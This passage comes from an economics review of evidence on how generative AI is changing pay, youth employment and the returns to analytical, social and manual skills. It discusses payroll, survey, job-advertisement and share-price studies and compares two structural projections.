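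The estimates of starting pay are less reliable than the official ones. Revelio infers much of this pay from job title, firm, location and seniority, using a mixture of sources. Estimated starting pay also fell more across all positions than at any single level of seniority, so a change in the mix of positions may explain some of the fall.

Some of the lost pay may reflect bargaining power rather than skill. Workers in exposed jobs became less likely to move straight to another employer, by 2.8 percentage points a year, or more than a quarter of the earlier rate. They also became less likely to leave over low pay. In a simple model that Azar and colleagues use, the gap between what a worker adds to revenue and what she earns, as a share of her wage, is

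gap = 1 / (2 × |e|)

where e is the percentage change in departures when pay rises by 1%. Their average estimate of e is −2.27, which gives a gap of 22%, so a worker who adds $122 earns $100. If e weakened to −1.8 (an invented figure), the same worker would earn about $95. Her skill would be as productive as before, but her employer could pay her less because she had fewer places to go.

### Fewer jobs for people in their early twenties

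The best-known study of employment, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

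By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by 4%. The shortfall arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, while young workers left those jobs no more often than before. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), using résumés and job advertisements, also found that fewer people were entering junior roles.

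Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used data from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, on how people in each occupation use Claude. Youth employment fell most where people mainly handed whole tasks to Claude, by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in such use. It did not fall in the same way where people mainly used Claude to help them do the work themselves. Among workers over 40, employment grew faster in occupations with more of such assistance.

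The ADP payroll records partly conflict with the Revelio estimates of pay. Among young people starting exposed jobs, real base pay shows no obvious relationship with exposure. Among people who stayed with one employer, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. ADP records what firms paid, so it is the better source on starting salaries, but the study leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares. These matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, and cuts to them would not appear in the study's data.

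### How much of this AI caused

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and some of the differences appeared before 2022. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes this objection using a large set of career records. In the ADP data, young people's employment in exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to unexposed jobs during the early pandemic, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022. But the end of the boom doesn't explain why the decline continued for more than three years.

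Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the result more, cutting the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample, the control cuts the gap to 6 points, which could be due to chance. The gap may shrink because something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what colleges teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without this control as a range. They also find the gap in occupations with few graduates, where it extends to workers up to age 30, so degrees don't fully explain it.

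Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, and firms that borrow heavily may have cut hiring. But occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and controlling for this sensitivity leaves the 18-point gap almost unchanged. The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and works best for goods industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rise affected software firms.

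Remote work is another possible explanation, because people who can work from home are harder to train. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work explained much of the apparent link with AI in data from online profiles and advertisements. In the ADP data, controlling for remote work narrows the gap only from 18 points to 15.

The gap is also smaller in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP sample, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, but differ on education, health and public administration. The 19% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to office jobs at large firms, but a poor guide to the whole economy.

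Graduate unemployment gives a weaker argument against blaming AI. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that unemployment rose over three years for young people with and without degrees, and infers that AI is probably not the cause. But many people without degrees also work in jobs exposed to AI, such as receptionist and file clerk, and a slow economy could raise unemployment for everyone while AI adds to it for some.

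A tight labour market could also narrow the college premium without AI. When employers can't find enough waiters or warehouse staff, they raise pay at the bottom, and graduates' pay advantage shrinks. This would better explain a fall in the premium that began when staff were scarce than one that continued as unemployment rose.

### Workers and firms that adopted AI

Asking workers whether they use AI is a more direct test than comparing exposure scores. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. All worked in one of 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. The study compared workers who had adopted chatbots with others in the same occupations who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

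Pay and hours changed by the same amount in both groups, with a margin of error small enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. This was true even of daily users and those who reported large productivity gains. In Denmark, too, employment of young workers in exposed occupations declined, but the decline was no steeper at firms that encouraged chatbot use than at firms that didn't. The earnings of adopters who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but there were too few of these adopters to affect the average.

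The Danish result is compatible with a fall in pay across exposed occupations. Suppose chatbots lower the market price of routine legal drafting by 5%. Lawyers who use chatbots and lawyers who avoid them would both be paid the lower price, so comparing the two groups would show no effect. A comparison between firms could miss an effect on hiring in the same way, if firms that have not adopted AI hire less because they expect to adopt it. The records also end in December 2024, before AI could do the long tasks it does now.

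Hampole, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller (2025) found that demand within American firms fell for the occupations and skills that AI affects most. Overall employment changed little because AI also made firms more productive, which led them to hire more people across all occupations. The data cover 2010 to 2023, so the findings mostly reflect older kinds of AI.

### Beijing's pay penalty

Some of the only evidence from outside rich countries comes from Beijing. In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected about 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 and averaged them by neighbourhood. They used five AI models to score how exposed each occupation was to generative AI. After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay fell by 13% to 14% for each additional standard deviation of exposure a neighbourhood had in 2018.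 The fall was 17.5% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, though the 2024 fall could be due to chance.

He and colleagues think the penalty depends on education and competition for jobs. In their equation, the effect of exposure on the logarithm of pay is

0.80 − 1.29 × education

where education is the average requirement in a neighbourhood's advertisements, in standard deviations from the city's mean. Exposure therefore raises pay in most neighbourhoods and lowers it where education is more than about 0.6 standard deviations above average. The equation for competition has the same form, and exposure lowers pay except where competition is below average. Both fit the idea that AI lets less qualified people do work that once needed a master's degree, while too many qualified people chase what is left.

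The evidence from these two equations is much weaker than the evidence for the overall penalty. The simplest version links one standard deviation more exposure to pay 2.3 times as high, whereas He and colleagues find a penalty when they compare pay before and after ChatGPT. It also links one standard deviation more education to pay more than five times as high, which is hard to believe. When He and colleagues tested whether the penalty after ChatGPT grew with education or competition, both estimates had the expected sign, but chance could explain them. Wages in exposed neighbourhoods had also been falling since 2021, when the government tightened rules for technology firms, but controlling for this didn't shrink the penalty.

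### Care, sales, management and the trades

If the return to other traits were rising, pay should be growing faster in work that relies on them. Hands-on work shows some sign of this. The least exposed occupations in the ADP data are largely manual jobs for men, and cleaning and healthcare jobs for women. Pay has grown more slowly in exposed occupations since 2022, so pay in hands-on jobs has on average risen faster than pay in office jobs.

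The evidence for sales and management is less clear. *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Chicago Fed working paper by Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), uses official employment and wage data for 2019 to 2024. Employment and pay both grew in the occupations where people can make most use of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, which include sales, customer service and programming. Pay also rose at every level of automation risk on Frey and Osborne's older measure, but employment did better in the low-risk group. By design, that measure tends to rate jobs that need social intelligence as low-risk. The data cover the whole pandemic and only two years of ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about AI's effects.

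The closest evidence on managers comes from Azar and colleagues, who found no clear fall in pay for senior positions. Researchers disagree on whether managers are exposed. *Practice Makes Perfect* puts financial managers and lawyers in the exposed group, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who use a different score, list them among jobs with relatively low exposure.

Higher pay for care workers would not by itself mean a higher return to patience, since patient and impatient carers could get the same raise.

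### The pay premium for AI skills

Job advertisements that ask for AI skills offer higher pay, and consultancies and companies that sell advertisement data have published large estimates of this premium. Much of it probably arises because well-paid jobs ask for such skills more often. Suppose 80% of advertisements that ask for AI skills are for jobs paying $120,000 and 20% are for jobs paying $60,000, while for other advertisements the shares are 30% and 70%. The averages are $108,000 and $78,000, a premium of 38%, even though no employer pays extra for AI skills.

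A better comparison would hold the job, firm and city fixed. Azar and colleagues do roughly this for starting pay, using the AI skills people list on their online profiles, but they call the comparison descriptive because pay may influence who lists such skills. In an IMF study cited by He and colleagues, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026) also find a premium for AI skills, alongside 3.6% less entry-level hiring. Even a real premium may not last, because people can learn to use a chatbot much faster than they can learn law.

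### Labour's share of income

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the full-year share is also below half, 2026 will be the first such year since records began in 1929. All human traits together, including reasoning, charm, diligence and looks, can earn no more than that share through employment.

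The ceiling doesn't determine the return to any one trait. If two people earn $60,000 and $40,000 and both lose half their pay, the first still earns 50% more. The share leaves out what people earn as owners. A founder whose good judgement lets her run a business with AI agents instead of staff earns most of her income as profit. If AI moves the rewards for judgement from salaries to ownership, wage surveys could record a falling return to ability even as some able people become much richer.

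### The traits missing from the data

All these sources group people by occupation, age, schooling or place. No published study seems to link workers' tested ability, social skill or looks to their pay since ChatGPT's release. The studies of freelance sites come closest, as they infer ability from proposals and past contracts.

Schooling can't fill the gap, because its return can fall while the return to ability rises. Suppose each year of schooling is associated with 0.2 standard deviations more ability, a standard deviation of ability pays 15 log points, and a year of schooling itself pays 4.5. The measured return to a year of schooling is then 0.2 × 15 + 4.5 = 7.5 log points. If ability comes to pay 17 and schooling itself only 3.5, the measured return falls to 6.9. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found these two measured returns in exposed jobs, and people would usually interpret the fall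 as a sign that employers had begun to value clever people less.

Some of the data that could settle this already exist. Researchers could compare the pay of the later American AFQT cohort before and after 2022. Denmark's records identify each worker, so researchers could in principle add school grades to the chatbot survey. But the Americans are now in their forties, and the largest changes so far have affected people in their early twenties.

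## Projections from economic models and stock prices

Economists lack data that link tested ability to recent pay, so they have turned to projections. They build a model of how skills determine pay, set its parameters to reproduce pay in past decades, then change which tasks machines do and calculate the new pay. Two teams have done this for AI. Both project that AI will narrow pay gaps, but one projects a higher return to social skill and the other a lower one. A third team has used share prices to infer which skills investors expect AI to favour.

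### Jobs as bundles of tasks

*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) treats an occupation as a bundle of weighted tasks, with workers dividing their time in proportion to the weights. In the paper's example, an occupation has four tasks with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, so someone with a five-day week would spend one day on the first task, two on the second, half a day on the third and a day and a half on the fourth.

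Part of a worker's pay is the same for everyone in the occupation. The rest depends on her skill at each task, multiplied by the task's weight:

log(wage) = μ + A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + A₃s₃ + A₄s₄ + ε

Here μ is the common part, each A is a task's weight, each s is the worker's skill at that task, and ε is luck that varies from year to year. Skill is also measured in logarithms, so a worker whose s is one unit higher does about 2.7 times as much of that task in an hour.

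Suppose a machine takes over the first task. Its weight drops to zero, and the worker spreads her freed day over the other tasks in proportion to their weights, which rise to 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375. The table compares two workers who are equally good at the three remaining tasks. The skill scores are invented, and the pay figures leave out μ and luck.

| Worker | Skill at the lost task | Skill at each other task | Log pay before | Log pay after | Change |
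|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the lost task | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Colleague who is weak at it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 |

The specialist's pay falls by about 18%, although she is as good at everything as she was before. Her colleague's pay rises by about 10%. The specialist used to earn 35% more than her colleague, and now they earn the same. For any worker, the change is

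weight of the lost task × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the lost task)

where the average uses the new weights. A worker who scores 3 on everything neither gains nor loses. Someone loses only by being better at the lost task than at the rest of the job, however able she is overall.

After automation, an extra unit of skill at the second task adds 0.5 to log pay, up from 0.4, while an extra unit of skill at the automated task adds nothing.

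Automation also changes μ. Cheap machine work raises output, but a larger share of revenue goes to paying for the machines, and the price of the output may fall if the occupation produces more. These effects change everyone's pay in the occupation by the same proportion, so they can't change which of two workers who stay in it earns more.

Freund and Mann let each worker have her own mix of skills, whereas Autor and Thompson rank all workers on a single scale of expertise. Freund and Mann's model can therefore include both a good analyst who is poor with clients and a poor analyst who is good with them.

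### Working out skills from pay

Nobody has tested a large sample of workers on dozens of separate tasks, so Freund and Mann had to estimate workers' skills. They first used language software to group about 19,000 task statements from O*NET into 38 clusters, based on the skills each task requires. For example, sanding walls and greasing crossing gates are both in the cluster for detailed manual tasks, while preparing reports and examining accounts are both in the one for processing and analysing records.

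A language model then estimated how people in each occupation divide their time among the clusters. Freund and Mann checked its estimates against O*NET's ratings of how important each task is and against a survey of workers. In an earlier version of the paper, Freund and Mann (2025) report that one task takes up more than half the working time in only 2% of occupations.

The pay data cover 6,033 Americans from 1979 to 2018 and come from the older of the two surveys that Deming compared. Freund and Mann's 2025 version explains the method with two occupations that both involve coding, one of which also involves writing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software engineers only code, while economists spend half their time coding and half writing. After subtracting the common part of pay, a woman's earnings as an engineer imply a coding skill of 0.2. Her earnings as an economist imply an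 average skill of 0.5, so her writing skill must be 0.8.

Even if she has only ever worked as an economist, her choice of job suggests that she doesn't code well enough to have earned more as an engineer. Freund and Mann combine thousands of such comparisons to find the distribution of skills that makes the observed careers most likely.

This method counts anything that raises a person's pay in jobs that use a task as skill at that task. If clients prefer good-looking advisers, a good-looking adviser will appear skilled at client work. The projected return to social skill could therefore include some of the beauty premium. A return based on questionnaires would include it only by accident.

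### Who gains and who loses

Freund and Mann used the 2024 version of the exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues to decide which work AI takes over. If the scores rate half of the detailed tasks in a cluster as fully automatable, AI does half of that cluster's work. Most of the work it takes over is information processing. They also set machine productivity just high enough for every occupation to use the machines. Wages therefore change mainly because people spend their time differently, not because machine work is very cheap.

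In this scenario, the return to analytical skill falls, while returns rise for social skill and for non-routine manual skill, the kind that skilled tradespeople use. People with strong analytical skills are over-represented among the losers, and people with strong manual skills among the winners.

Low earners gain slightly more than high earners, because analytical skill is more common among high earners. Average changes range from a loss of about 1% to a gain of about 3% across the whole range of pay. Automating other kinds of work could have the opposite effect. When Freund and Mann simulated automating different task clusters, automation that lowered the return to analytical skill tended to favour low earners, but the correlation was only −0.24.

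People in occupations moderately exposed to AI see their pay rise on average, because machines take over their chores and leave them more time for what they do best. Pay falls on average for people in heavily exposed occupations. Many financial and records clerks, for instance, chose their jobs because they were good at processing information, and machines take over that task.

Clerks whose pay falls can also find it hard to leave, because their next-best jobs often use the same skill and now pay less too. Many therefore stay and accept lower pay. Meanwhile, some outsiders gain by moving into clerical work. For example, someone who is good with customers but poor with records may now be able to do an office job that would previously have paid her badly.

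This movement of workers makes occupational averages misleading. In the 2025 version, which held the price of each occupation's output fixed, average pay in the most exposed occupations rose, largely because different people were doing the work. Many of the workers who held those jobs before AI ended up worse off. The official wage statistics that Azar and colleagues used could hide large gains and losses in the same way. Freund and Mann expect this problem to be worse for AI than for industrial robots, because people differ more in their skill at the tasks that language models can do.

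### How far to trust the projection

Freund and Mann tested the model on the past by comparing its results under task weights from before and after 2000. The return to social skill rose in the model, as it had in practice, according to Deming and to Edin and colleagues. Employment in the model also grew in the lowest-paid and highest-paid jobs and shrank in the middle, as economists have observed.

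The test is weaker than a true forecast because the model was estimated on pay data through 2018, which already reflect these changes. Estimating the model only on data from before 2000 would have given a harder test. The comparison with earlier estimates of returns also covers social skill but not the fall in the return to cognitive ability, the trend most relevant to what AI might do.

Wages vary about as much in the model as in the real data, with a standard deviation of log wages of 0.57 against 0.54. But only 13% of the model's variation is between occupations, compared with 30% in reality. The model also assumes that changing occupation has no cost, so people move more readily than real workers do. A clerk who wants to become an electrician needs years of training, and the projection leaves out what she would lose during that time.

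The estimated correlation between analytical and social skill is 0.10, at the bottom of the range that Benzell and Myers collected. If the true correlation were 0.7, at the top of that range, most people who lost from a lower return to analysis would also gain from a higher return to social skill, and there would be much less reshuffling of pay.

In the model, people's skills never change. In reality, higher pay for work with clients would lead more people to train for it, as Swedish families seem to have done with reasoning, and the extra supply would limit the gain in pay.

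The most serious limitation is the assumption about which tasks AI takes over. The return to social skill rises because the exposure scores assign AI mostly information tasks, which gives the remaining tasks more weight in the wage equation. Since those scores came out, AI has outperformed elite debaters at persuading people in writing. If AI also took over some persuading, teaching or advising, the same equation would give a lower return to skill at those tasks. Freund and Mann say their method can be rerun with other scores or for humanoid robots, which could also reduce the projected gain for manual skill.

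### When workers learn on the job

Althoff and Reichardt's model lets people's skills change over their careers. It starts from test scores and questionnaires in the same survey, which measure manual, mathematical, technical, verbal and social skills. People in the model learn from tasks somewhat beyond their skills, less from tasks that are far too hard, and nothing from tasks they have already mastered.

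In this model, AI can take over a task, make everyone faster at it, or lower the skill it requires, which Althoff and Reichardt call simplification. They estimate that a worker whose skill is one level below what a task requires, on O*NET's seven-level scale, produces 4.3% less of it than a qualified worker. The loss depends on the square of the shortfall, so it rises quickly. In the middle scenario for AI progress, the most common change is a one-level reduction in a task's requirement. The table applies their estimate to a requirement in one skill.

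| Worker's shortfall before AI | Output compared with a qualified worker, before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| One level | 96% | 100% | 4% |
| Two levels | 84% | 96% | 14% |
| Three levels | 67% | 84% | 25% |

The table leaves out a general advantage that skilled workers keep in every task, but it shows why simplification narrows pay gaps. Simplification causes the 24% fall in the ratio of high to low wages that Althoff and Reichardt project. Without it, inequality would rise slightly.

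Average wages rise by 28%, mostly because AI makes people faster. Task simplification alone lowers them by about 3%, because people learn less from easier tasks. Verbal and technical skills decline most. Shen and Tamkin saw the same problem on a small scale among software engineers.

Althoff and Reichardt project that AI will lower the return to all five skills they study. They measure AI's value to people entering the labour market with different skills as the permanent pay rise that would be worth the same to them. Each extra level of verbal skill lowers that gain by 0.8%, the largest reduction for any skill. The returns to manual and mathematical skills fall least, so law, politics and philosophy degrees lose value relative to engineering and architecture degrees. The November 2025 version of the paper found that the return to mathematical skill rose. The version seven months later found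 that it fell, though by less than most, so small differences in these rankings deserve little weight.

| | Freund and Mann | Althoff and Reichardt |
|---|---|---|
| How they measure skills | Inferred from pay and job choices | Tests and questionnaires |
| Whether skills change | No | Yes, through work |
| What AI does | Takes over tasks | Takes over tasks, speeds them up and makes them easier |
| Return to analytical skill | Falls | Falls most for verbal skill, least for mathematics |
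| Return to social skill | Rises | Falls |
| Return to manual skill | Rises for non-routine work | Falls slightly |
| Gap between high and low pay | Narrows slightly | Narrows by 24% |

The disagreement about social skill comes from different accounts of how AI affects the tasks people keep. Suppose a firm gives its complaints staff an AI assistant. In Freund and Mann's scenario, the assistant does the paperwork and staff spend more time with angry customers, so tact is worth more. In Althoff and Reichardt's, the assistant also suggests what to say, so a tactless agent does almost as well as a tactful one. The trial by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which novice support agents gained most, fits the second account. But it covered written support, and suggested replies are less useful to someone dealing with a customer face to face.

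The two projections agree more about analytical skill than they first appear to. Freund and Mann's analytical category includes both quantitative work and writing, such as producing technical documents, so a large fall for verbal skill and a small one for mathematics would show up as a fall in that category.

Althoff and Reichardt's result depends heavily on the simplification estimates, which came from asking language models how much skill each task would require once workers had AI. Lowering a task's skill requirement can only favor less skilled workers. Some trials found the opposite. In Kenya, for example, stronger business owners gained from an AI adviser and weaker ones lost.

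Althoff and Reichardt checked their estimates against job advertisements. Where they predicted more simplification, advertisements used less specialised vocabulary after 2022. By early 2026, each standard deviation of predicted simplification was associated with vocabulary 0.4 standard deviations less specialised, a trend that did not appear before ChatGPT. But employers could also start using AI to write advertisements in those years, which might change the vocabulary without changing the jobs. Cantarella and colleagues used O*NET's ratings instead and found that required proficiency had risen for the capabilities most exposed to AI.

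Radiology gives some support to the simplification account. Althoff and Reichardt report that employment of American radiologists grew by 23% between 2016 and 2024, compared with 10% for all occupations. Their pay grew by 30%, compared with 37% for all occupations. So although radiologists' pay reached record highs, it fell relative to average pay, as we would expect if AI lets more doctors do the work well.

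The average wage gain is much more sensitive to the model's assumptions than the narrowing of pay gaps. When Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adopting AI, estimated from American survey data for 2024, the gain drops from 28% to 0.3%, but the wage ratio still falls by 15%. The model also has no unemployment, so a displaced telemarketer always finds another occupation, and the projection omits losses such as those from a year without work.

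### What investors seem to expect

Share prices are a different kind of forecast, because investors lose money when they are wrong. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses records from OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. The records cover 380 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, from January 2024 to April 2026.

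Borri and colleagues combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one index of AI use. For each listed company, they measured how its share price moved in weeks when AI use grew unusually fast, after removing market-wide movements. The fifth of companies with the most positive link later outperformed the fifth with the least positive link by 0.6% a week.

They then used company exposure to calculate exposure for 649 occupations. Suppose a burst of AI use raises share prices by 0.5% in retail and lowers them by 0.3% in health (the numbers are invented). If 60% of the people in an occupation work in retail and 40% in health, the occupation's exposure is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18. They compared the occupations' exposure with O*NET's descriptions of each occupation. For each kind of content, the table gives the difference in exposure, in standard deviations, between occupations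 that are one standard deviation apart in that content.

| What the occupation involves | Difference in exposure |
|---|---|
| Non-routine interactive tasks | +0.16 |
| Non-routine analytical tasks | −0.17 |
| Social skills | +0.11 |
| Analysis and mathematics | −0.14 |
| Extra effect of combining social skills with analysis and mathematics | −0.03, which could be chance |

Investors seem to expect AI to favour companies in industries that employ people to communicate, and to do less for those that employ people to analyse. Borri and colleagues found no extra benefit for occupations that need both social and cognitive skill. This differs from Deming's finding that social skill paid more to people with higher cognitive ability.

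In the more detailed results, not all people skills had a positive link with exposure. Communication had a strong positive link, at 0.26, but service work had a negative one, at −0.13, and healthcare occupations had negative exposure. Nursing is one of the main occupations on Imas's list of relational work, so the share prices give little evidence that investors expect AI to benefit care. Non-routine manual work had a positive link of 0.30, in line with Freund and Mann's projection for the skilled trades.

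All these links are weak. Task and skill content explains only 2% to 11% of the differences in exposure between occupations. The share-price measure's correlations with the usual AI exposure scores are also below 0.08 in either direction. Borri and colleagues argue that this is because their measure captures something different from what AI is technically able to do, but random movements in share prices over a short period would also produce weak correlations.

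### From share prices to wages

A higher share price means investors expect a company to make more profit, which can happen whether its workers gain or lose. Suppose a chain of shops employs 1,000 sales staff on $40,000 each. AI gives all of them expert knowledge of the products, which makes experienced staff easier to replace, and the chain cuts pay by 5%, raising its annual profit by $2 million. If investors expected this, the chain's shares would rise as AI spread, and the method would assign positive exposure to selling. The method would give the same result if AI had made the staff better at selling and the chain had raised their pay while keeping part of the gain.

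The first possibility is hard to dismiss, because Azar and colleagues found signs that workers in exposed occupations had lost bargaining power. In Freund and Mann's model, by contrast, competition removes all profit, so the gains from AI go to workers and customers rather than shareholders. If real firms worked like that, share prices would contain no information about AI's effect on pay. They reflect wages only if firms keep some of the gains and share some with staff.

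The method also cannot distinguish between people in the same industry. An accountant and a sales assistant at the same retailer both get the retailer's exposure, so the exposures of their occupations differ only because of where else accountants and sales assistants work. Retail had the most positive exposure of the broad industries that Borri and colleagues compared. Anything that lifted retail shares in weeks of fast AI growth, even by coincidence, would therefore make social skill look valuable. The 649 occupations share far fewer industries, so they are not 649 independent pieces of evidence. The study's margins of error do not account for this, so they are probably too narrow.

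Many nurses and teachers work for governments or charities, which have no shares, so their exposure has to be estimated from listed companies in the same industries. OpenRouter's customers also include many software developers, so the index may track programmers' use of AI more closely than its use in shops or hospitals.

Share prices can still help show which industries investors expect to grow. A growing industry has to hire, and it has to raise pay unless workers are easy to find. In Freund and Mann's equation, higher pay would raise μ for the industry's occupations, but it would not show whether the better communicators in those occupations gained more than their colleagues. Researchers could learn more by tracking pay in the most exposed occupations. If pay there rose along with share prices, workers would be getting some of the gains investors expect. If only share prices rose, the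 extra value of social skill would be going to shareholders.
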